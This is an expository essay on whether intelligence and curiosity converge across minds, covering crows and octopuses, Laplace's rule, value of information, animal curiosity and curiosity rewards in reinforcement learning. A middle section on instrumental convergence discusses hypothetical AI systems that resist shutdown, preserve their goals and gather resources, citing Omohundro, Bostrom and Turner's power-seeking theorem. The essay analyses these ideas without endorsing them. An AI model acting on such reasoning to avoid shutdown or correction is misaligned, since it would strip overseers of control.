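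Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, take a position between the two. They find that experiments often repeat their results when described broadly, for example by which genes change rather than which exact mutations occur. They also find that convergence in nature is more common than many biologists once expected, but becomes less likely as lineages diverge. WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* describes Jonathan Losos's research on Caribbean lizards, which evolved similar legs and tails separately in similar habitats. Losos says convergence and its absence are both common, and that biologists should now ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

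### Crows and octopuses

Humans last shared an ancestor with crows about 320 million years ago and with octopuses about 600 million years ago. The older ancestor was probably a small, worm-like animal. Neither ancestor is likely to have been very good at solving problems, so crows and octopuses can show whether problem-solving requires a brain like ours.

Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik (2002) put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket in nine trials out of ten. Christian Rutz and colleagues (2016) later found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have applied an existing habit to a new material rather than invented the technique.

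A later experiment is harder to explain this way. Auguste von Bayern and colleagues (2018) gave eight New Caledonian crows pieces that were too short to reach some food but could fit together. Four joined the pieces without being trained to, and used the longer tool to get the food. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows assemble tools from several parts.

Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba (2016) gave seven octopuses an L-shaped container of food on the other side of a transparent wall. The container would fit through a small hole in the wall only if the octopus sometimes pushed it or let go instead of pulling. Once the octopuses had learned this, the researchers changed the container's starting position, replaced the wall with an opaque one, and finally varied the position at random. Each change slowed the octopuses at first, but all seven mastered every version.

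| | Humans | New Caledonian crows | Common octopuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can adjust their behaviour to a new mechanical problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handle objects skilfully | With hands | With beak and feet | With eight arms |
| Have a layered cortex | Yes | No, most of the forebrain consists of clusters of cells | No |
| Have most of their neurons in the brain | Yes | Yes | No, about two thirds are in the arms |
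| Grow up with their parents | Yes | Yes | No |

All three animals also have good eyesight, good memories and unusually many neurons for animals of their kind. An octopus has about 500 million neurons. Crows' neurons are so densely packed that their forebrains can contain as many as the forebrains of some monkeys with much larger brains. Crows and octopuses also explore unfamiliar objects, and some appear to play.

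Problems of this kind can be solved without a layered cortex. They can also be solved without a long childhood or a social life, since octopuses live for only a year or two and mostly alone. Social life may still explain how humans became so intelligent. We can't tell from the experiments what is unnecessary for science and other human achievements that crows and octopuses lack. Those may require language and a long childhood.

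### How much can a few lineages prove?

Suppose that humans, elephants, dolphins, crows and octopuses all have some trait. We can use a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to estimate how likely the next intelligent lineage is to have it. Let p be the unknown fraction of intelligent lineages with the trait, and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. If all n lineages examined so far have the trait, the probability that the next one has it is

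∫ p^(n+1) dp ÷ ∫ p^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second integral is the chance of n lineages in a row having the trait, averaged over every value of p, and equals 1/(n + 1). The first is the same average for n + 1 lineages in a row, and equals 1/(n + 2). With no examples the rule gives 1/2. One lineage with the trait raises the probability to 2/3, and five raise it to 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

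The probability is 6/7 only if the five lineages are independent. If humans, elephants and dolphins inherited the trait from an early mammal, they count as one case, which leaves three independent cases and lowers the probability to 4/5.

Even the remaining cases may share older biological components. Conway Morris points out that many of the steps needed for a nervous system took place in single-celled organisms, long before any animal had a brain. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated a mouse gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies where eyes don't normally grow, and the flies grew extra eyes there. Mice and flies have very different eyes, but they inherited some of the genes for building them from the same ancestor. Crows and octopuses could likewise have separately evolved intelligence using components they both inherited.

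The human case has another weakness. People ask whether all intelligent beings are curious because humans are curious, so the human case would have fitted whether curiosity was common or rare. Without humans, and the elephants and dolphins that inherited the trait from the same ancestor, only crows and octopuses remain, and the probability is 3/4. If those two also inherited the trait from an ancestor they share with us, no independent case is left, and the probability returns to 1/2.

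A similar problem affects estimates of how common intelligence is. Wherever somebody asks the question, at least one intelligent species must have evolved, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. We therefore seem able to learn little about the odds from our existence. Some philosophers disagree, because they think we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with many observers.

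All five lineages also evolved on one planet, with the same chemistry, gravity and oceans. Studying more species from Earth can't show how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that whatever made the trait common here is missing on another planet. If it is missing, we know nothing about how common the trait is there and should put the probability at 1/2. If it is present, we can use the 3/4 estimated for Earth. Averaging the two gives a probability of 5/8, or about 63 per cent, that a lineage on another planet has the trait.

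We also have to count the lineages that lack a trait. If s out of n lineages have it, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Only one of the five lineages has built spacecraft, so the rule gives 2/7 for the next. If we leave out humans because we are the ones asking, the count is zero out of four, and the rule gives 1/6.

That 1/6 comes largely from the assumption that all values of p are equally likely, which is another use of the principle of indifference. Statisticians sometimes prefer Harold Jeffreys's starting assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. One lineage with a trait then gives 3/4 instead of 2/3, and five give 11/12 instead of 6/7. With so few cases, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption, and the evidence can't show which one is right.

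### Ideas that are hard to miss

An explanation of why a trait appears can apply to other planets even if all our examples come from this one. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky offers such an explanation for certain ideas. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the simplest Turing machines one by one and examined what each did. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

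Minsky concludes that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will soon discover counting, long before it finds any alternative. He calls this the sparseness principle. There are only a few very simple sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences, so it is usually impossible to change one consequence slightly without changing others. If 139 and 145 were the same number, for example, then 6 would have to equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. Such a system has uses in mathematics, but it would be useless for keeping track of sheep.

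Minsky gives a related argument for dividing the world into objects. Fifty features can combine into 2^50 possible scenes, or about a quadrillion. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. Recognising objects lets a mind apply what it learned in one scene to another. He thinks causes and goals are useful for similar reasons, although he admits he can't prove every problem-solver must use them.

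Unlike a simple counting argument, Minsky's argument includes a search process that tries simple things first. But evolution doesn't work through a list of Turing machines, and what counts as simple depends partly on the materials a brain has to work with. Humans also give us reason not to expect exact counting too soon. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) found that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. They could match a row of objects with an equal number of others, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity.

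Crows and monkeys both seem to have a rough sense of number. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder (2015) found cells in the brains of crows that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, as some cells in monkeys' brains do. This supports the idea that number is useful to very different brains, but it doesn't show that they will all develop arithmetic.

Minsky thinks his claim may hold only for fairly early stages of mental development, when beings are still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. He also warns that we can't tell which ideas are simple by how easy they feel, since standing on two feet feels easy to us but might astonish an alien. He says sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can have all kinds of variations.

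Minsky's argument is therefore strongest for numbers, objects and causes. He hopes it also covers ideas useful for trade, such as utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to somebody. The argument gives much less reason to expect aliens to share a human emotion or a moral code with many exceptions, because other minds could have evolved any of countless alternatives.

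## What does almost any goal give a mind reason to do?

Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that most goals give a mind reason to take the same intermediate steps. A novelist and a burglar, for example, want different things, but both need to stay alive, and both can use money and a good map of the city. If the claim is true, we can predict something about what a mind will do without knowing its ultimate goal. The claim would apply to animals and aliens as well as machines, although the people who developed it were thinking mainly about AI.

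In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same subject, is a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computers and energy, which would help it play. Finally, it has a reason to keep its goal, because an agent whose goal is changed may work against what it used to care about. For example, an agent that loved books would do so if an arsonist altered it to want to burn them.

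In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping those goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. He counts learning about the world as part of thinking better. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger, and most adults have good reason to file a tax return without feeling such a tug.

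Each reason on the list has exceptions. An agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, because partners would then trust it with better deals. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, to deter attackers. An agent may also find that rivals have already taken all the resources within reach, or that getting more isn't worth the effort.

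*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) objects specifically to the claim that almost any goal gives a mind reason to keep that goal. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do anything its present goals require. This is a good objection to calling the change irrational, but a weaker one to predicting that agents will try to keep their goals. An agent that foresees the change will judge it by its current goals. Most people would refuse a pill that made them care only about manufacturing titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be glad later that they had taken it.

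### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, state part of this idea mathematically. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They define an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the reward it could expect from then on if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions.

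Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average, and one that can choose among n states gets n/(n + 1). More options therefore give an agent more power, whatever it turns out to want.

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right path leads to a corridor with two rooms, and it can stay in either one forever. The agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms in six ways. Going right is best in four of them, because the 3 is in one of the rooms, and going left is best in the other two. If there were 1,000 rooms and all the rewards were different, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one of every 1,001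 arrangements.

Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each set of final states. They prove that if one set contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with a "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour survival without the agent needing to fear death, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

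The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and always knows what state it is in, and that the environment has the right symmetry. The result about final states also applies only to agents that care about long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues have a similar result for agents that care more about the near future, but fewer environments meet its conditions. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved this. They also point out that gaining power can be a detour, since the theorem predicts where the agent will end up, not how it will get there.

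The count also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight. As with other arguments that count possibilities, it becomes a probability only if we know how goals arise. Natural selection doesn't set rewards at random. It usually favours animals that try to survive, but a female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. Staying alive helps with most goals that take a long time, but less with a goal that is nearly complete.

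### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks that arguments for instrumental convergence often confuse what is valuable to have with what is worth pursuing. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligent machine that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

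Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He models this ignorance by giving each possible future an independent random score for how much Sia wants it. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as poverty and wealth, because for every set of desires that favours one option, there is an equally likely set with all the likes and dislikes reversed.

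He does find three biases. Sia will lean towards options that leave less to chance. In many decisions she will also lean towards keeping her desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can either take the first of ten different prizes and end the game, or wait and choose from the other nine. She will take the first prize only if she likes it best, and the chance of that is one in ten.

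The bias towards options that leave more choices later agrees with what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random and she sticks to a plan picked at the start, she will probably play.

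This example also shows how odd random desires are. We can't infer Sia's opinion of a future with eleven paperclips from her opinion of an otherwise identical future with ten. The goals of animals, and the goals people try to give machines, are usually more orderly. An animal that wants to feed its young today will probably want to feed them tomorrow, and a good supply of food will help on both days. Instrumental convergence is more plausible for orderly goals that take a long time, and Bostrom claimed it only for a wide range of goals. But Gallow is right that we can't predict what an agent will do from a list of useful things until we know what the agent must give up to get them.

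### What information is worth

We can calculate both how much information benefits an agent and the most the agent should give up to get it. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 4 units of something it wants, such as meals or paperclips, or open a box that has a 30 per cent chance of containing 10 units and is otherwise empty. The box is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, so an agent that knows nothing else should take the 4.

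If the agent could look inside first, it would choose the box when the box was full and the sure 4 when it was empty. Before looking, it can therefore expect

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

units. Knowing what is in the box is worth 5.8 − 4 = 1.8 units. If a look costs 1 unit, the agent should pay, since it can expect to finish with 4.8. If a look costs 2, it can expect to finish with only 3.8, so it should take the sure 4 without looking.

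The value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect if it learns something before choosing and what it can expect if it chooses straight away. For a question with possible answers e,

value of information = Σ P(e) max U(a | e) − max U(a)

where P(e) is the probability of each answer, U(a) is the expected value of an action a, and U(a | e) is its expected value once the agent has learned e. "Max" means that the agent takes the best action available.

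Imperfect information is worth less. Suppose a test is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the box is full or empty. The result will be "full" 38 per cent of the time (24 per cent correctly and 14 per cent wrongly). After that result, the box has a 24/38 chance of being full, so it is worth about 6.3 units and the agent should open it. With the test, the agent can expect 0.24 × 10 + 0.62 × 4 = 4.88 units, so the test is worth 0.88 units.

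A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing to the agent, because no result would change its choice. A "full" result raises the chance that the box is full from 30 to about 39 per cent, but the box is then worth only 3.9 units, so the agent should still take the 4.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

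To prove this, let A be the action the agent would choose without the information. The agent could still choose A whatever answer it learns, and A's value averaged over the possible answers is the same as before. But for each answer the agent chooses the action that then looks best, which is at least as good as A. Its average result therefore can't be worse, and it is better if some possible answer makes another action better than A.

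The theorem is about averages, so an agent can still be unlucky. If the test that is right 80 per cent of the time is free, an agent that uses it will open an empty box 14 per cent of the time and get nothing instead of 4. The test is still worth using, because 24 per cent of the time the agent gets 10 instead of 4.

An agent can also have reason to gather information for ever. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting and inspecting them, because every check slightly raises the chance that it will find and correct a mistake. It has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

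Good's ideal agent revises its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that after it learns something, its new probability for any event is its old probability for that event given what it learned. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to agents that remain unsure of what they have observed, such as somebody who glimpses a colour in poor light. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly. A person who knows that a worrying test result will make him panic may reasonably prefer not to take the test.

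The proof also needs exact probabilities. Someone might think the chance of a full box lies somewhere between 10 and 60 per cent but be unwilling to name a single figure. In *Can free evidence be bad*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible rules philosophers have proposed for them.

### When it is better not to know

Outside the theorem, the most common reason to remain ignorant is that gathering information, storing it and thinking about it take time and resources. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then digests part of its brain, because an animal that never moves again has little use for that part. Similarly, a person with a reliable doctor can do without a medical education.

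The main drawback of gathering information is often the time it takes. A mouse that waits to see whether a shadow belongs to a hawk may learn the answer too late to run. If looking took no time, Good's theorem would apply and the mouse should always look.

Other agents can also make knowledge harmful. Robbers have a reason to threaten a shop assistant who knows the combination to the safe, and less reason if they can tell she doesn't know it. Even if learning the combination took her no effort, her knowledge changes what other people do. Good's proof assumes that looking affects nothing that matters except the agent's beliefs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay on a philosophy blog, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when people state it without such assumptions.

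Gallow gives an extreme case in which a predictor that never makes mistakes has studied an agent's program. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back, and otherwise none. The agent will learn the prediction before deciding whether to hand one back, unless it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

If the agent learns the prediction, it will refuse to hand back a paperclip, because doing so would gain it nothing. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it no paperclips. If the agent gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor did, it will hand one back, and so it will have received the 100. It finishes with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that could commit in advance to handing one back would do better, because it could learn the prediction and finish with 99.

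Few animals meet perfect predictors, but a social animal meets others that respond to what it knows. This can make avoiding information worthwhile, but only in particular situations. Almost every long-term goal, by contrast, involves some decision that more knowledge could improve.

### Exploring and exploiting

Agents often have to act in order to learn. The textbook example is a gambler with a row of slot machines and a limited number of pulls. The gambler can exploit what he knows by playing the best machine he has found so far, or explore by trying another, which may be worse.

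Suppose one machine always pays 4. Each of the others has a one-in-ten chance of being a machine that always pays 10; otherwise it never pays. The first pull on an untried machine pays 1 on average, which is 3 less than the gambler would get from the sure machine. If the new machine turns out to be good, he gains an extra 6 on every later pull. The chance of that is one in ten, so the expected gain is 0.6 per later pull, and he needs five later pulls to make up the 3.

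With 100 pulls left, the gambler should therefore try new machines until he finds one that pays 10, and then stay with it. If he still hasn't found one when six pulls are left, he has nothing to gain from looking further and may as well return to the machine that pays 4. With three pulls left, trying a new machine gives him an expected total of 10.2, compared with 12 from the machine he knows.

Most real choices have less predictable results, so one trial reveals little, but the same reasoning applies. As time runs out, each discovery is worth less, while each trial still costs the same. If the machines change occasionally, old knowledge goes out of date, so the gambler should keep exploring for longer.

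An agent that doesn't know how long it has left can use its chances of survival to decide whether to explore. If the gambler has a five-in-six chance of being able to continue after each pull, he can expect five more pulls after the next one, which is just enough to make a new machine worth trying. A safer life makes exploration more worthwhile, so the reasons to survive and to learn support each other.

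An agent can explore a great deal for this reason without liking novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend its first million years using up a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, never repeating one. When it no longer expected to find anything noticeably better, it would turn all the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that until the end of time.

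The same reasoning covers discoveries whose use nobody can foresee. If one odd patch of ground in a thousand hides something worth 500 units, looking under a patch is worth half a unit on average, and an agent should look whenever doing so uses up less than that. It needs only a record of how often such searches have succeeded, and it need not enjoy them. It has no reason to investigate anything that it is sure will never affect its decisions. Most agents, for example, have no reason to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, but one of Bostrom's imaginary machines does, because counting them is its only goal.

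## Does a mind need to feel curious in order to investigate?

An ideal agent gathers information whenever it expects the information to be worth the effort. People seldom make this calculation. Someone who overhears half of a quarrel on a train wants to hear the rest without first considering whether it would be useful.

### What makes people curious

Daniel Berlyne began the experimental study of curiosity in the 1950s. According to *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, he thought people explore either to resolve a particular uncertainty or because they are bored and want something new. For example, someone might climb into the attic to identify a strange noise, or flick through television channels out of boredom.

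In 1994 George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap is uncomfortable and closing it is pleasant, much as eating relieves hunger. This "information gap" theory predicts that people will often become more curious as they learn about a subject, because they start to notice what they don't know. In Loewenstein's example, someone who knows 47 of the 50 American state capitals is more likely to be bothered by the ones they don't know than someone who knows only three.

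Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) tested the theory with trivia questions. Students rated how curious they were about each answer and how confident they were that they already knew it. They were least curious when they had no idea or were almost certain, and most curious in between. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes more recent theories, in which people also become curious when they expect to learn something soon.

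In their 2015 review, Celeste Kidd and Benjamin Hayden treat curiosity more broadly, as a drive for information. Babies and animals can't report how they feel about a gap in their knowledge, but researchers can observe what they look at. Kidd had earlier found that seven- and eight-month-old babies soon looked away from sequences of events that were very predictable or very unpredictable. Kidd and Hayden think the function of curiosity is to motivate learning, and they recommend studying this function separately from curiosity's mechanism, evolution and development.

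### Paying for useless knowledge

In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported an experiment in which two thirsty macaques chose between coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, with equal chances whichever target it had chosen. After one colour, a shape shown during the wait revealed which drink was coming. After the other colour, the shape was random. The monkeys could not use the information to change the drink, but both came to prefer the informative colour. Dopamine neurons that responded to signs of a large drink also responded to the prospect of information.

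*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a later version of the experiment, with three targets that led to an informative shape 100, 50 or 0 per cent of the time. The monkeys strongly preferred the 100 per cent target to the 50 per cent target, and the 50 per cent target to the 0 per cent target.

Getting the information in these experiments required no sacrifice, but some animals will give up food or drink for it. Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner (2011) let pigeons choose between a key that always led to 3 food pellets and a gambling key that led to 10 pellets a fifth of the time and otherwise to none. The gambling key gave only 2 pellets on average, but a coloured light showed at once whether the pigeon had won. The pigeons preferred the gambling key, giving up a third of their food. When the colours no longer showed anything about the outcome,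 they preferred the key that always gave 3 pellets. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues mention a similar result in monkeys, which gave up juice to learn about future rewards.

These animals may not have wanted knowledge for its own sake. *The modulation of savouring* explains the monkeys' choices by the pleasure of anticipation, since a monkey that knows a large drink is coming can enjoy the wait. This explanation works less well for people who look for answers that may hurt. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) left people waiting in a room with ten trick pens, some of which gave an electric shock. People clicked about five pens on average when they couldn't tell which ones gave shocks, and about three when the pens were labelled.

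Curiosity also resembles hunger in the brain. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* reports that deciding to satisfy either one activates the nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system. The title of *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* indicates that people are no less curious about an answer when they expect it to take more work. Curiosity therefore differs from a calculation of whether to look for the answer, which would have to include that work. Likewise, people are just as hungry when the nearest restaurant is far away, although they may decide not to go.

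### Curiosity in other animals

Many animals explore things that are neither food nor danger. Rats prefer complicated mazes to simple ones. Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson (1999) gave eight giant Pacific octopuses a floating pill bottle, and two of them repeatedly squirted water at it so that it drifted round the tank and came back. They compared this to bouncing a ball. In 2006 Michael Kuba and colleagues gave 14 common octopuses plastic bricks and other objects, and nine of them behaved in ways the researchers counted as play. Octopuses grow up alone, so play doesn't require companions or a protective parent.

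These octopuses lived in safe tanks with regular meals, which may have mattered. Sofia Forss and colleagues (2015) found that wild orangutans usually kept their distance from unfamiliar objects, while orangutans in zoos approached them almost at once. Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues (2002) gave new objects to captive parrots of 61 species. Island species, which often have fewer predators, tended to explore for longer, and so did species that eat nuts, which take some work to open.

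A calculation with invented numbers shows why danger should make such a difference. Suppose that an animal gains 2 units of food on average by examining an unfamiliar object, but if it dies, it loses the 100 units it could expect to gather in the rest of its life. Examining objects is worthwhile only if the risk of death each time is below 2 per cent. The animal would gain an average of 1.5 units per object on an island where the risk is 0.5 per cent, but lose an average of 1 unit on a mainland where the risk is 3 per cent.

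The differences between parrots fit the idea that curiosity is an adaptation with drawbacks, which natural selection favours only where the benefits are larger. Wild and captive orangutans have much the same brains, but the captive ones are bolder. Safety may not be the only reason, because zoo orangutans also grow up among people and their belongings. Whatever the reason, the wild ones are evidence that an ape can be intelligent and show very little curiosity about new things.

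### The same job without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any mind with difficult goals has to investigate, but deny that it has to feel curious. Soares made the same point in an earlier post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, which separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until it makes sense. The second is the drive that evolved to produce them in humans. The third is an enjoyment that humans value for its own sake.

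A capable machine needs the useful behaviours that curiosity produces, but Soares argues that it could have them without the drive or the enjoyment, just as it could protect itself without fearing death.

A mind doesn't need to feel curious even to make discoveries whose use nobody can foresee, since a record of past searches can justify looking. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that human hunches about what to investigate come from a long history in which some kinds of investigation proved useful. People get very curious about a squawk from the bathroom, but they don't wake up wondering whether their hands are still attached. Another mind could study the same history and adopt a policy of always investigating squawks.

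Such a mind could also correct its policy much faster than evolution corrects a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long accepted the story that Thor threw lightning bolts when he was angry, while many students today are bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning. People can already investigate without curiosity when they have a reason. Somebody who has just inherited a house may study inheritance tax rules carefully and be bored throughout.

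Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a mind without a drive to be curious would have no reason to add one. The chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without enjoying its victories. A mind that doesn't choose its actions by how they feel would not add curiosity for the pleasure of it. A mind that does seek pleasure could arrange to feel it all the time, not only when it learned something.

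Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This part of their argument is weaker, because a mind that values discovery for its own sake has the same reason to keep that goal as it has to keep any other. They allow for this by making an exception for AIs that prefer to investigate in an emotional way. If minds tend to keep the arrangement they start with, it matters a great deal whether a mind can start without the drive.

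### Boredom

Boredom stops people from repeating an activity when they have nothing more to gain from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that calculating when to explore serves a similar purpose. They imagine a cheesecake-lover that samples every plausible recipe and then eats the best one forever. It isn't missing anything that would serve its goal, because while using up its first galaxy on recipes, it would also have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of helping. It would know that humans would find its life boring, but it would have no reason to care.

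The calculation doesn't reproduce everything boredom does for humans. Many people know what their favourite dish is and still don't want it every night. A varied diet provides nutrients that no single food contains, which may be why people tire of a food while they are eating it. But people also want variety in music, conversation and work, and not only to find what they like best. A mind that seeks novelty only to find something better will stop once it expects no improvement, unlike one that values novelty for its own sake.

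### How would a mind get started?

A reader of Soares's post granted that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked "how do you get there?" To calculate what information is worth, an agent needs to know roughly how likely each answer is and how much each would help. A newborn animal knows neither, because it hasn't investigated anything yet. If no action has ever brought it a reward, every action looks equally pointless. A curiosity drive solves this by making discovery rewarding from birth.

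This is the best argument for a built-in drive, and it would explain why young animals need one more than experienced adults do. But a mind could also start investigating by acting at random until something good happened, or by assuming that anything it hasn't tried is good. Suppose an agent has three levers that give rewards of 2, 5 and 3, and it assumes that any lever it hasn't tried gives 10. It pulls one lever and gets 2, so it tries another, which it still expects to give 10. It wants only the rewards, but after three pulls it has investigated every lever, and it settles on the one that gives 5.

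A mind could also start with what others have learned. Another reader of the post points out that a kitten has to play at hunting because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. Robot cats could all begin with a copy of the same experienced brain. They could also explore as a group without any single robot behaving as if it were curious. Each would act stubbornly on a different theory, and the rest would learn from whichever succeeded.

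The same reader lists conditions under which a curiosity drive is useful. The environment must contain some novelty, but not so much that what an animal learns is useless later. The animal must be able to remember and use what it discovers, and it must live long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the downsides. Plants don't meet several of these conditions, and the reader adds that herbivores aren't very curious either.

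### Machines with a curiosity reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward. If rewards are rare, it may never find one. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed adding a reward for curiosity. The program would learn to predict what it was about to observe, and would earn more reward the worse its prediction was. It would therefore seek out whatever it couldn't yet predict.

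*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this that worked in video games. Trying to predict every pixel in an image is hopeless, since even leaves moving in a breeze would constantly cause errors. The program therefore also learned to look at two successive images and work out which action it had taken between them. This task only required it to represent what its actions could affect, so it could ignore the leaves. Its curiosity reward was its error in predicting this simplified description of the next image.

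Pathak and colleagues tested the program in a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, where the only ordinary reward was for finding a vest about 270 steps away. The curious program learned to find the vest every time, while a program without the curiosity reward never did. When they moved the starting point 350 steps away, the curious program succeeded in about two thirds of the training runs. When they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the programs reached the vest. The curious program must therefore have benefited from being rewarded for encountering what it couldn't predict, and not just from receiving extra rewards.

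Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed all ordinary rewards from 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The programs were not given the score during training, but in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games they earned more points than a program acting at random. They learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When two curiosity-driven programs played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

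As Burda and colleagues acknowledge, people design games to reward players for reaching new places. In some of the games, curious programs did worse than chance. The experiments are good evidence that a curiosity drive can get a learner started, but they don't show how often the natural world rewards curiosity as much as a game does.

A curiosity reward also can't make a program look for something it has no hint exists. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' program learned to get through more than 30 per cent of the first level without seeing the score. It then reached a pit it could cross only by pressing a particular sequence of 15 to 20 keys. With 14 possible actions at each step, a program choosing at random would produce a given sequence of 15 about once in 1.6 × 10^17 attempts. The program had never seen anything beyond the pit, so it had no curiosity reward to guide it across.

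### The noisy television

A reward for bad predictions can also trap a program. Suppose the program can either visit a room with a pattern it can learn or watch a television showing random static.

| Visit | Error in the room | Improvement in the room | Error at the television | Improvement at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
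| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

If the program's reward is the size of its error, the television soon becomes more rewarding than the room and stays that way. Burda and colleagues put such a television in another maze of nine rooms and gave their program a button for changing the channel. The program then took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although it sometimes succeeded in very long runs. Making the program ignore whatever it can't affect doesn't solve this problem, because the program changes the channel.

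Schmidhuber had already proposed fixing this in 1991 by rewarding improvement in the program's predictions. The program in the table would then visit the room until it had learned the pattern, and would have no reason to watch the television. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, treats this kind of improvement as essential to curiosity. Babies who look away from very unpredictable sequences also behave as if they cared more about progress than surprise.

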